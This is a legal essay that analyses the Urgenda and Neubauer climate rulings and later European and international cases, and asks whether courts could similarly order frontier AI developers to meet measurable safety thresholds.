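# Could courts order AI developers to meet numerical safety targets? The Urgenda and Neubauer climate rulings as a model

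## What the Dutch and German courts ordered

In *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands* and *Neubauer et al. v. Germany*, citizens challenged their government's climate policy and won, at least in part. In *Urgenda*, three Dutch courts in turn held between 2015 and 2019 that the state had to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. In *Neubauer*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 2021 gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to specify how emissions would fall after 2030, but did not set a percentage itself.

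Both cases are government framework litigation, the term that *Challenging government* (2022), a report from the British climate economics research centre CCCEP, uses for suits against a government's climate policy as a whole rather than a single permit or power station. The report counted at least 80 such suits up to July 2022, in the national courts of 24 countries and several international courts. Claimants filed just under half of them in 2021.

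In both Urgenda and Neubauer, judges relied on a broadly worded right to issue an order with a deadline, which makes the cases attractive to anyone who hopes courts could hold AI developers to measurable safety limits. But the two orders differ in kind, and summaries often blur the difference, so their exact terms matter.

### Urgenda: at least 25% by the end of 2020

Urgenda (short for "urgent agenda") is a Dutch foundation that grew out of a research institute at Erasmus University Rotterdam in 2008. In November 2012 it wrote to the prime minister and asked the state to commit to cutting carbon dioxide emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020. The state secretary for the environment replied a month later that she shared Urgenda's concerns and agreed that a cut of 25% to 40% had always been the objective of collective action among countries. She promised to work with partners at home and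 abroad, and Urgenda then sued the state.

The Dutch government had meanwhile weakened its climate target. From 2007 it had worked towards a 30% cut in emissions by 2020, but after 2011 it lowered this to 20%, the target for the European Union as a whole. At the 2015 hearing, the state expected to reach only 14% to 17%. Urgenda sued in its own name and for 886 individuals, asking the court to order a 40% cut, or failing that at least 25%.

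In its judgment of 24 June, The Hague District Court (2015) ordered the state to limit the joint volume of Dutch annual emissions, "or have them limited", so that by the end of 2020 the volume would be at least 25% below the 1990 level. The quoted words matter because most Dutch emissions come from power stations, factories, farms and cars that the state does not run. The court still held the state responsible for the total because the state has the power to regulate these sources.

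The court refused nearly everything else. It would not go above 25%, the bottom of the range that climate scientists and negotiators had treated as necessary for developed countries, because a higher figure would have interfered with the government's discretion. It rejected a series of requested declarations as unnecessary given the main order. It also refused to make the state issue a public statement on climate risk in Urgenda's words, and it rejected the claims of the 886 individuals because, in its view, they had no sufficient interest separate from Urgenda's. The binding part of the judgment contains no fine for missing the target, but it makes the order provisionally enforceable, so the state had to start complying at once, without waiting for the outcome of any appeal.

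The state appealed, but The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) upheld the order unchanged on 9 October. The court could not have ordered a cut of more than 25%, because Urgenda had not appealed against the refusal of a higher figure. The forecast emissions cut for 2020 had risen to 23%, with a margin of 19% to 27%, partly because statisticians had revised the 1990 baseline upwards. The court found that margin unacceptable, given the danger of climate change.

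The legal basis did change on appeal. The district court had relied on the private-law duty of care, the duty not to expose others to unreasonable danger. The appeal court relied on human rights. In human-rights review, judges test what a government does, or fails to do, against rights in a constitution or a treaty. According to the University of Victoria's case summary, *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*, Article 120 of the Dutch constitution bars judges from testing acts of parliament against the constitution, but under Article 94 a statute gives way where it conflicts with a binding treaty. The European Convention on Human Rights therefore serves much of the purpose in the Netherlands that a bill of rights serves elsewhere. Urgenda relied on the Convention's Articles 2 and 8, which protect life and private and family life.

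The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) rejected the state's last appeal on 20 December, which made the order final a little over a year before its deadline. The state had argued that a cut of this size would need new statutes, and that a court may not order a parliament to legislate. The judges accepted that rule but read it narrowly, as barring only orders to pass legislation with a particular content. A court may therefore order a public body to reach a certain goal, as long as it leaves the government and parliament to choose the measures, including any laws.

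### Neubauer: a duty to plan beyond 2030

The German case arose from the Federal Climate Change Act of 12 December 2019. The Act required a cut in emissions of at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and divided the allowed emissions year by year among sectors such as energy and transport. Its long-term aim was greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050. It contained almost no rules for the period between 2030 and 2050, except that the federal government was to set further annual amounts once, in 2025, by ordinance (a regulation that ministers issue under powers from parliament).

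Four groups challenged the Act, or the lack of adequate climate measures, before the Federal Constitutional Court. Eleven individuals and two environmental associations filed the first complaint in 2018, before the Act existed. Ten German minors brought another, and fifteen people from Bangladesh and Nepal brought a third. The case is named after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, who belonged to a group of nine people, some of them minors, living on German islands or near the coast. This group wanted much steeper emissions cuts, arguing that Germany needed a 70% reduction by 2030, according to Natural Justice's *Neubauer et al. v. Germany* (2022).

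All four groups filed constitutional complaints. The Federal Constitutional Court's *What is a constitutional complaint?* says that anyone who claims an act of public authority has violated one of their fundamental rights can file one. The court can declare the act unconstitutional, declare a law void, or send a case back to another court, but it does not award damages. The University of Victoria's *German Klimaklage (Neubauer, et al. v. Germany)* notes that such a proceeding technically has no defendant, although parliament and the government both filed statements defending the Act. A constitutional complaint can challenge only acts of public authority, so nobody could file one against a company.

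The eight judges ruled unanimously on 24 March 2021 and published the order on 29 April. Its operative part does four things that matter here:

- It dismisses the complaint of the two associations, which had no rights of their own at stake.
- It finds that the provisions on the 2030 target and the annual amounts conflict with fundamental rights, but only "insofar as they lack" adequate rules for setting new targets from 2031 onwards.
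- It rejects the complaints in all other respects.
- It requires the legislature to enact the missing provisions by 31 December 2022, and adds that the existing ones "remain applicable" in the meantime.

The court did not strike down any part of the Act or find a violation of the right to life. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the press release that accompanied the order, states that the judges could not find a breach of the state's duty to protect life and health. The 55% target stayed in force, and the court did not order the 70% target the complainants wanted. Summaries of the case often get these points wrong. Climate Case Chart's *Neubauer et al. v. Germany*, an entry in a widely used database of climate cases, describes the court as "striking down" parts of the Act. International IDEA's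 *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* says the court "struck down (or required revision of)" parts of it, and reports a violation of the right to life.

The mistake is understandable, because the provisions that the court called incompatible with fundamental rights contain the 55% target. A reader has to notice the word "insofar" to see that the court objected to the lack of adequate rules for the years after 2030. Parliament's decision in June 2021 to raise the 2030 target to 65%, which the court had not required, probably added to the confusion.

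The Neubauer order required parliament either to set the annual emission amounts after 2030 itself or to give ministers much more detailed criteria for setting them. If ministers kept drawing up the plans, the law had to state how often new ones would appear and ensure that they came early enough, and reached far enough ahead, for people and firms to adapt. The amounts had to shrink steadily and lead to climate neutrality. Parliament could choose the percentages within those limits.

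### Result orders and target-setting orders

In Urgenda, the Dutch court issued a result order, which fixed what the defendant had to achieve and by when, but left the means open. In Neubauer, the German court issued a target-setting order, which requires a defendant or a legislature to set its own quantified targets by a deadline.

The Dutch and German orders differed in what counted as compliance. The Dutch government's compliance depended on how far emissions in 2020 had fallen from their 1990 level, so a government that had passed a dozen climate laws but cut emissions by only 22% would have failed. The German order required the legislature to enact, by the end of 2022, adequate provisions for the years after 2030, which it could have done before emissions fell at all. The Federal Constitutional Court also remarked that missing the 55% target would breach the statute but would not in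 itself breach the constitution.

*Prompting climate change mitigation through litigation* draws a similar distinction between "holistic" cases, which concern the overall effort that a state or other body owes, and "atomistic" ones, which concern a necessary step such as adopting a national strategy. Its example of a holistic case is Urgenda. A defendant can obey an atomistic ruling and still fall short of its overall duty. The article also describes "incomplete" holistic cases, in which claimants ask a court to declare an effort insufficient without determining what would be enough. Neubauer does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because the court required a plan, which is a step, but also tied it to an end point, which limits how weak the plan can be.

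Each kind of order has a drawback. For a result order, judges need a number that they can defend as law. The German judges thought they had none, because they considered the estimates of Germany's remaining carbon budget (the carbon dioxide it could still emit within a given temperature limit) too uncertain to serve as an exact benchmark. A target-setting order avoids that difficulty by having someone else work out the number, but how well it protects the claimant depends on the standard a court could later use to reject a weak target. Germany had such a standard because parliament had written the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement into its own statute.

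### From governments to AI developers

A lawyer in an English-speaking country would call an order like the Dutch one an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, rather than to pay money for harm already done. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands started from the general rule that the government may be ordered to perform a legal duty, "as anyone may be", at the request of the party to whom it owes that duty. A Dutch court could therefore give a company such an order too, provided that the company has a legal duty to perform.

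The companies in question are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, these developers already face considerable liability under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, because it imposes on everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm or property damage. But liability normally means paying after an accident, whereas an order modelled on Urgenda would have to apply before one. It would also need a safety target to replace the 25% emissions cut.

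For AI, the equivalent of an emissions target would be a safety threshold, a measurable limit on risk or behaviour that an AI system or its developer must not exceed. Suppose a court ordered a developer to ensure that, by a certain date, its model gave usable help with making a biological weapon in fewer than one in 100,000 attempts under an agreed test. That would be a result order, and the developer could choose between retraining the model, filtering its answers and restricting who may use it. If the court instead told the developer to publish its own limit by that date, with a schedule for tightening it, that would be a target-setting order. The first difficulties would be justifying a limit of one in 100,000 rather than one in 1,000, and designing the test.

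A claimant who wanted to carry the method of the two climate cases over to AI would have to get through five steps:

1. Find a duty. The Dutch courts ended with the rights to life and to private and family life, the German court with a right not to have the burden of cutting emissions unfairly shifted into the future. An AI claimant needs a rule that makes a risk unlawful before it has hurt anyone.
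2. Find a number. Urgenda could point to a range from the UN's climate science panel that governments had repeatedly endorsed. For a safety threshold, a judge would want a figure with a comparable pedigree.
3. Choose a defendant. Both climate rulings bound states. A claimant could likewise sue a government for failing to regulate AI, or go after the developer directly and give up the arguments that work only against public authority.
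4. Frame the order. It has to be definite enough to enforce and still leave the technical choices to the engineers. If the search for a number has failed, a target-setting order may be the only kind left to ask for.
5. Check compliance. Countries compile emissions inventories every year, by methods that exist independently of any lawsuit. A court that fixed a limit for an AI model would need someone able to measure the model against it, with access that the developer might not wish to give.

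## How the courts found a legal duty to cut emissions

Neither Urgenda nor the German complainants could point to a statute that entitled them to what they sought, so the judges had to derive a duty from more general rules. The Dutch and German courts considered five between them. Three each supported an order: the law of negligence, the human rights to life and to private and family life, and the general freedom to live as one chooses. The other two were constitutional duties, one to protect life and health and one to protect the environment. The German judges accepted that both duties exist but could not find that parliament had breached them.

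### Negligence and the open cellar hatch

The district court in The Hague first rejected most of the law that Urgenda had cited. Article 21 of the Dutch constitution requires the authorities to keep the country habitable and protect the environment, but leaves them to decide how. The UN climate convention, and the rule that states must not damage one another's territory, create obligations between states, which a foundation cannot enforce. The court also held that Urgenda could not rely directly on the European Convention on Human Rights, because a foundation cannot be physically injured and has no private life.

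That left Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, the general provision on unlawful acts. It covers conduct that breaches an unwritten standard of care towards other people, which judges work out case by case. In the leading decision, from 1965, a man delivering soft drinks to an Amsterdam café had left a cellar hatch open, and a customer fell in. To decide whether the delivery man had been careless, the judges asked how likely it was that somebody would fail to look out, how likely an accident then was, how serious it might be, and how much trouble a precaution would have been.

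The district court acknowledged that climate change differs from an open hatch, since nobody can tell exactly when or where the harm will occur or how severe it will be, but it adapted the test to climate change anyway. The judges considered the extent of the damage, how far the state could foresee it, how likely it was, what the state had done or failed to do, how burdensome precautions would be, and how much discretion the state needed for its public tasks.

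The state hardly disputed the damage, its foreseeability or its likelihood. It agreed that warming threatened serious and irreversible harm, and it had known of the danger since 1992, when countries concluded the UN climate convention. It argued that it emitted no greenhouse gases itself, but the judges answered that it could control the national total and had accepted responsibility for it by joining the convention. On the burden of precautions, the court counted the state's abandoned 30% target against it, because the state never argued that cost or new science had made it drop the target. At the hearing in April 2015, the state confirmed that the Netherlands could still meet a European target of 30% if one came into force.

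The judges went back to the treaties to decide how much discretion to leave the state. Dutch courts assume that the state means to honour its international obligations, and they interpret open standards in national law accordingly. The district court called this a "reflex effect". The climate convention calls for precaution despite scientific uncertainty, for fairness towards later generations, and for industrialised countries to take the lead. Applying those principles, the judges concluded that a careful state could not aim for less than the minimum cuts that scientists and governments considered necessary.

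Lawyers disputed this reasoning from the start. One objection was that the reflex effect turns commitments that governments had deliberately kept non-binding into binding law. The district court replied that it used them only to fill in a standard of care, much as a hospital's own protocol can count against it in a malpractice case. Another objection was that the hatch test suits a defendant who creates a specific danger for people nearby, whereas the state is more like the café's inspector than the delivery man. The court answered that the state controls total national emissions. That is a good answer when the defendant is a government, but it would not help against a defendant without regulatory power, who would have to have created the danger directly.

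The outcome also depended heavily on what the state admitted. The judges said they had no expertise in climate science and would rely on the parties' submissions and the facts both sides accepted. They would have faced a far harder case if the state had denied that climate change was dangerous.

### The rights to life and to private and family life

The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) made human rights the basis of the case by correcting the district court on a point of procedure. Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights limits who may apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention. The district court had held that this limit also prevented Urgenda from relying on the Convention in Dutch courts. The appeal judges held that Dutch law alone decides who may sue in the Netherlands, and Article 3:305a of the Civil Code allows a foundation to sue on behalf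 of a large group. Since Dutch residents could rely on Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention, Urgenda could do so for them. The judges did not need to decide whether Urgenda could also sue on behalf of future generations or people abroad, because living residents, especially the young, would feel the harm in their lifetimes.

Both articles impose positive obligations, meaning that a state must protect people as well as refrain from harming them. The appeal court found a "real threat of dangerous climate change" that could kill members of the current generation or disrupt their family life. The state did not contest Urgenda's claim that inadequate climate policy would lead to hundreds of thousands of victims in Western Europe alone in the second half of the century.

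The state argued before the Supreme Court of the Netherlands that climate change was not a specific enough danger for the European Convention on Human Rights to apply, because its causes and effects are global. The court rejected this argument step by step.

The judges in Urgenda first considered when the state's duty to act arises. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state must take suitable steps once it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people. The judges read "immediate" to mean that the risk is "directly threatening the persons involved", rather than the ordinary sense that it will happen soon, so a hazard that will materialise only decades from now can qualify. This reading was the most important step in Urgenda's case because it allowed the court to find that the state must act now against a slow danger.

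The state also argued that the two articles guarantee individual rights and do not protect society as such. The court held that they protect the population as a whole as well as individuals, and that when an environmental hazard endangers an entire region, everyone living there can claim protection.

The judges also held that the duty to take preventive measures applies "even if the materialisation of that danger is uncertain", which they linked to the precautionary principle. A "sufficiently genuine possibility" of the harm occurring was enough.

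Finally, the judges held that the state must act but may choose how, as long as its measures are reasonable and suitable. A court can check whether the policy is consistent and the measures come in time, and it can demand an explanation. The judges quoted *Jugheli v. Georgia*, a case about air pollution from an industrial plant, in which the Strasbourg court required the government to justify the burden on local residents "using detailed and rigorous data". The Dutch state had once considered a 30% cut by 2020 necessary, and it weakened its case for deference by lowering the target to 20% without explaining scientifically why that would be responsible.

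The duty may not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the state, and a state that has taken suitable measures does not breach the Convention merely because they fail. The duty also does not by itself specify how much a state must cut emissions. The Supreme Court said that the size of the Dutch contribution is in principle a political decision, and that courts may set a minimum "only in clear-cut cases". The 25% figure came from a separate argument about scientific and international consensus.

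The most common criticism of this reasoning is that the Strasbourg judgments the Dutch courts relied on dealt with local hazards, such as a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and mudslides in a Russian town. In each, the victims lived close to a danger that the authorities could have dealt with locally. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the Strasbourg court had never decided a climate case. It could have asked for an advisory opinion, but it considered the answer clear enough, and both parties wanted a judgment before the end of 2019. Each element of the argument did have some support in earlier cases, which had covered long-term risks, risks to whole areas, and dangers created by private companies, but no earlier case had combined these elements for a hazard of this scale.

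According to the court, the two articles concern the measures a state takes, "not the achievement, or guarantee of the achievement, of the envisaged result". Yet the order it upheld specifies only a result. These are consistent only if the 25% cut counts as the measure and the prevention of dangerous warming as the result. That reading is defensible, since nobody made the state answerable for the temperature. But the state still carried the risk of missing 25% for reasons such as a cold winter, even if its policies were sensible.

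Another objection was that cuts in one small country hardly change the danger to its own residents. The court answered that states share responsibility for the danger and each must do its own part.

### Germany accepts a duty to protect, but finds no breach

The German judges started from almost the same premise. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects life and physical integrity. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) that this right obliges the state to protect people against environmental harm "regardless of who or what circumstances are the cause", and that the duty covers climate change. The state must act before anyone is hurt, and its duty extends to generations not yet born, although they have no rights that anyone could enforce for them today. The judges derived a parallel duty from the right to property,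 since flooding and rising seas could make houses and whole settlements uninhabitable.

The complaint failed because of the standard of review. A right against interference forbids the state to do something particular, which a court can identify fairly exactly, but a duty to protect can be met in many ways, and parliament is entitled to choose among them. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore finds a breach only if the state has done nothing or adopted plainly unsuitable measures, if its measures are completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal.

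The Climate Change Act passed each test. A plan that never reached neutrality would have been plainly unsuitable, but the Act aimed for neutrality by 2050. Relying on adaptation alone would have been completely inadequate, but Germany was not doing that. The complainants' best argument was that the Act fell significantly short because it rested on the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C, when only a strict 1.5°C limit would protect life and health. The judges replied that the science was uncertain enough to leave parliament a choice, and that adaptation, such as better flood defences and corridors that bring fresh air into hot cities, could reduce the remaining risk to people.

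The judges thought it conceivable that Germany also owed protection to the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, but left the question open. They said any such duty would differ in content, because Germany cannot build dykes or redesign cities in other countries.

The German judges knew the Dutch ruling and cited it, yet reached a very different result. They also remarked that the European Convention did not appear to give more protection than the Basic Law, although the Dutch courts had used the Convention to uphold an order for a 25% cut. The results differed partly because the Netherlands had lowered its target without a scientific reason, whereas Germany had just written a target and a date for neutrality into law. The courts also applied different tests. The Dutch judges asked whether the state had fallen below an agreed minimum and found that it had, while the German judges looked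 for a manifest failure and found that parliament had made a debatable choice.

Critics of the German approach fairly object that a duty this easy to satisfy protects nobody from a government that acts but does too little. The usual reply is that a stricter test would make judges choose between flood defences and emissions cuts, and voters can hold parliament, but not a court, accountable for that choice.

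### Article 20a and the obligation to reach climate neutrality

The complainants also invoked Article 20a of the Basic Law, which requires the state to protect "the natural foundations of life", partly out of responsibility towards future generations. When Germany reformed its constitution in 1994, parliament placed the article outside the section on fundamental rights, so nobody can file a constitutional complaint based on Article 20a alone.

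Article 20a is vaguely worded, but the Federal Constitutional Court held that it is "a justiciable legal provision" and not just a statement of aims, meaning that judges can test legislation against it. The court reasoned that elections push politicians towards the short term, and that the people whom climate change will affect most "naturally have no voice of their own" in today's politics. If parliament alone could decide what Article 20a means, the article could not correct that bias.

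The judges then reasoned that an obligation to protect the climate must include the aim of climate neutrality, because warming stops only when emissions fall to a level that no longer adds to the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The obligation does not override every other interest, but it carries more weight against them as warming proceeds.

The court took the temperature limit from the Climate Change Act, which names the Paris goal as its basis. The judges treated this goal as parliament's own definition of what Article 20a requires. Parliament may change the definition, but only openly, in a legislative process that the public can follow. A weaker goal would also need a justification, such as new research showing that warming does less damage than scientists now fear. Every court in this field has to find a standard, and judges can borrow one from the legislature instead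 of inventing it, but only where the legislature has committed itself to one.

Even so, the judges did not find a breach of Article 20a. An official advisory council estimated that the emissions allowed under the Act would use up nearly all of Germany's remaining carbon budget by 2030, but this estimate was too uncertain to prove that parliament had exceeded the limit.

### How emissions today restrict freedom later

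At this point the complainants had lost on the duty to protect and on Article 20a. They won because the court joined Article 20a to a right that none of them had put at the centre of their case, the right to freedom. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Nearly everything people do, from commuting to heating a home, still causes carbon dioxide emissions directly or indirectly. The Basic Law protects all of it, at the very least through the general freedom of action in Article 2(1).
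2. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, and nobody can yet remove it on a large scale. Any limit on warming therefore leaves a finite amount to emit.
3. Article 20a forbids the state to let warming continue without end. As the finite amount shrinks, the state must restrict activities that cause emissions more and more severely.
4. Every tonne that the Act allows before 2030 reduces what the law can allow afterwards. In the court's words, the later restrictions are "already built into the generosity of the current climate change legislation".
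5. The Act therefore affects the complainants' freedom now, and the state must justify it now.

The judges called this an "advance interference-like effect", and it is the reason the case did not fail like the others. German courts review an interference with freedom much more strictly than a failure to protect. The court treated generous emission limits as something close to an interference, so it applied the stricter review to a law that, on its face, restricted the complainants very little.

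The state can justify interfering with a fundamental right only if the interference is proportionate, and the court applied that test across time. One generation may not "consume large portions of the CO2 budget" while doing little to reduce emissions and leaving its successors to make drastic cuts. The judges said fundamental rights applied this way are intertemporal guarantees of freedom, which means today's law may not push an unfair share of restrictions onto later years.

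How severe those restrictions will be depends on the time available to prepare. A ban on petrol cars restricts people little if clean vehicles and the factories to build them already exist, but otherwise it takes away their mobility. Nobody knew exactly how much Germany could still emit, so the court could not say that life after 2030 would become unbearable. It held that a serious risk was enough to require precautions, and it chose a plan as the precaution. If parliament announces early that transport will get only small emission allowances from a certain year, carmakers can develop alternatives, and people can consider the change when choosing a job or a place to live.

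The court applied the same reasoning to standing. A complainant must normally be affected already, and the restrictions were a decade away. But because emissions are irreversible, a complaint in the 2030s might come too late to achieve anything. The complainants in Germany therefore had standing, even though nearly everyone else in the country was in the same position. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use this argument, since German restrictions would never apply to them.

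The argument depends most on two of its five steps. If a machine could cheaply remove carbon dioxide from the air, generous emission limits today would not restrict anyone's freedom in 2035. And without Article 20a, a later parliament could keep permitting emissions. The complainants would then suffer from heat and floods but not from restrictions, and their case would rest on the duty to protect, the claim they lost.

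The freedom argument has admirers, but to some critics it seems the wrong way round, because it protects people from future climate policy and not from climate change. On this view, a claimant can win by fearing a future driving ban but not by fearing a flood. In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds, since cutting emissions early and steadily reduces both dangers. But the objection does identify a real limit, which is that the argument covers only harms that the state will one day have to prevent by restricting people's freedom.

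Critics also object that the court read Article 20a into the fundamental rights, although parliament had chosen in 1994 to keep it out. The judges gave the conventional answer that any interference with freedom must comply with the whole constitution, so a person who complains of an interference can always have it checked against the other provisions.

The court found the carbon budget too uncertain to prove a breach of Article 20a but certain enough to establish a threat to freedom. These findings are less contradictory than they seem, because a judge needs to know where a limit is only when deciding whether parliament has exceeded it. The court could find a serious risk of hardship after 2030 because cautious estimates indicated one and the true budget might as easily be smaller as larger.

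### What Strasbourg confirmed in 2024

The Dutch courts had applied the European Convention to climate change without a precedent from the European Court of Human Rights. That court set one on 9 April 2024 in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*. The applicants were four individual women and an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are at greater risk from heatwaves than most people. The Grand Chamber, the court's largest formation, held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8.

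The ruling confirms the core of the Dutch position. Under Article 8, people can demand that the authorities protect them effectively against serious harm to their health or quality of life from climate change. States have little discretion over whether to fight climate change and what goals to set, but wide discretion over the means. Similarly, the Dutch courts can review the goal but leave the measures to politics. The judges also stressed that the burden has to be shared fairly between generations, the central concern of the German ruling.

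The European Court of Human Rights' reasoning, however, gave some support to the critics of Urgenda. The Dutch judges had presented their conclusion as following from existing cases. The European court reached a similar conclusion, but considered that its existing environmental case law did not address the special features of climate change and that it needed "a more appropriate and tailored approach", so it developed new tests. Because it developed those tests for climate change, it remains open how far they apply to any other hazard.

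The Strasbourg court was cautious about who could sue. The Convention does not allow anyone to sue purely in the public interest, and because climate change affects everybody, the judges set a very high threshold for individuals to keep that restriction intact. An individual must be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for personal protection. None of the four women met this threshold. An association can bring a case if it is lawfully established, if its purpose includes defending the human rights of its members or others against climate change, and if it is genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that its members would qualify as victims on their own. Associations can therefore bring climate cases in Strasbourg, which the Supreme Court of the Netherlands had assumed Urgenda could not do. In Germany, by contrast, individuals could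 complain but associations could not.

The European Court of Human Rights also found that Switzerland had violated the association's Article 6 right of access to a court, because Swiss judges had failed to engage seriously with its claim. A national court that dismisses such a case without considering the scientific evidence now risks violating the Convention for that reason alone.

On the content of the duty, the judges listed what they would examine. A state's authorities should have had regard to the need to:

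- set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify total emissions until then, by means of a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
- adopt intermediate targets and pathways that can in principle meet the overall goal;
- provide evidence of whether they are meeting the targets;
- keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
- act in good time and consistently when they draft and carry out the rules.

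The court assesses the list as a whole, so a gap on one point is not necessarily a violation. Switzerland had several gaps. In its conclusion, quoted in Jean-Monnet-Saar's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the court found "critical lacunae" in the Swiss rules, including a failure to quantify emission limits "through a carbon budget or otherwise", and noted that the country had missed earlier reduction targets. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the judges connected the duty to the commitments states had made in the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement.

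Baehr (2025), the applicants' lead counsel, predictably reads the judgment as an obligation to establish a national carbon budget that is fair and compatible with 1.5°C, and to legislate accordingly. That reading fits the judges' insistence on quantification, but the words "or otherwise" allow for an equivalent method, and the court did not calculate a budget or name a percentage. It left Switzerland to work out the necessary measures with the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that supervises compliance with its judgments. The Strasbourg court thus confirmed the legal basis of Urgenda, but what it required of Switzerland looks much more like Neubauer, in that a state must set numerical targets capable of reaching the goal.

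Other limits became clear the same day. The court declared two further climate cases inadmissible, as Verfassungsblog's *The Meaning of Carbon Budget within a Wide Margin of Appreciation* (2024) records. *Carême v. France* failed because the applicant, a former mayor, no longer lived in the coastal town whose future he feared for. In *Duarte Agostinho*, young people from Portugal sued their own country and 32 others. They had not first gone to the Portuguese courts, and the judges refused to hold the other states responsible for people outside their territory merely because their emissions cross borders. The judges decided the Swiss case under Article 8 alone and did not rule on the right to life under Article 2, whereas the Dutch courts had relied on both articles.

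The British judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter on Article 8, argued that the majority had gone beyond interpreting the Convention and created a new right and a new form of standing that the states never agreed to. The majority answered that the Convention has to respond to present conditions, and that rules designed for a single polluting factory would leave people without protection against a danger with countless sources. Eicke's criticism is strongest on standing, because the court made it easier for associations to bring complaints than for the people they represent. But the alternatives of admitting complaints from practically everyone in Europe or from no one were unattractive.

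### The International Court of Justice in 2025

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on the climate obligations of states worldwide. The UN General Assembly had requested it after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. Unlike a judgment, an advisory opinion is not binding, but national courts can use it as an authoritative statement of international law.

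The opinion strengthened the duty. The judges treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal that countries had agreed on under the Paris Agreement. They held that a country's discretion over its national climate plan is limited, because the plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to that goal. They also found that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, requires every state to use the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system. They described the standard of care as stringent, given how serious the threat is. They added that a clean, healthy and sustainable environment is a precondition for enjoying many human rights.

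The opinion made the "reflex effect" in the Dutch reasoning somewhat less awkward. In 2015 the district court had used international commitments only to interpret a national standard of care, because they gave Urgenda no rights. A judge who takes the same approach today has a much clearer account of what international law requires. However, states still owe these obligations to each other, and the opinion contains no percentage for any country.

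The court also explained that a state breaks the law by failing to take appropriate care to protect the climate, not by emitting greenhouse gases as such. A state can therefore be responsible for emissions from private companies if it did not regulate those companies with due diligence. The court did not decide what legal duties the companies themselves have.

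## Whether the same duty covers AI risk, and who could sue

The governments in the climate cases had already accepted that warming was dangerous, so the judges could concentrate on what the state had to do about it. Someone suing over AI could not count on the same concession. Hardly anyone denies that AI systems can do harm, but experts disagree about whether they could cause a catastrophe, and no European court appears to have ruled on the question. Judges would have to work from older cases about other hazards, the closest of which concern a rubbish tip in Istanbul, buried waste near Naples, a German nuclear reactor and the particle accelerator at CERN.

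### Dangerous activities under the European Convention

On 28 April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in the Ümraniye district of Istanbul. The dead included nine relatives of a man who had built a house nearby without permission. Two years earlier, experts reporting to a local court had warned that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. The authorities received the report, but the city council took no urgent measures and opposed an attempt to close the site temporarily.

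In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. It said that the duty to protect life covers "any activity, whether public or not" that may endanger life, and applies all the more to activities that are dangerous by nature. States must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of these dangerous activities, with rules that match the level of potential risk. The rules must require operators to take practical precautions and include procedures for finding technical faults and human errors. The court also stressed the public's right to information about the danger.

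Much of this would apply to frontier AI. It makes no difference that private companies train the models, and a law that covered everything on the judges' list would resemble the AI safety laws that some legislatures have already passed. But the court found a duty to take preventive measures at the tip only because the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to the people living there. Turkey argued that the danger had not been immediate. The judges answered that it had existed long before the experts described it and could only have grown while the tip operated unchanged. Nobody disputed that rotting waste produces methane. The remedy was also clear, because Turkish regulations already required a system for releasing the gas safely.

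A comparable expert report on AI would help a claimant a great deal. If a government's own testing institute warned that a model on the market could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the government could hardly deny knowing of the risk. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments including those of Germany and the Netherlands acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. A claimant could cite the declaration to show awareness, but such a general statement carries less weight than the Turkish report on the tip because it does not identify a particular model and how that model could fail.

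### How much uncertainty the judges accept

The European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) is more useful to an AI claimant, because the science in that case was disputed. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in a part of Campania called the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires). About 2.9 million people live in its ninety municipalities. In 1996, a parliamentary commission reported the dumping and a rise in cancer deaths. The following year, an informer told another commission about the systematic burying of hazardous waste, and the state kept his testimony secret until 2013. Italy's main defence was that nobody had proved the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness.

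The judges did not require proof that pollution had caused a specific illness. They found a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, and held that doubt about the precise effects on a given person did not remove the state's duty to protect. Investigating the risk is one of the most important parts of that duty, because a state could otherwise escape it by failing to look. Heri (2025) observes in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* that a real and imminent risk can now take the place of proof of causation, and adds that this was the first pollution case in which the court found a violation of the right to life.

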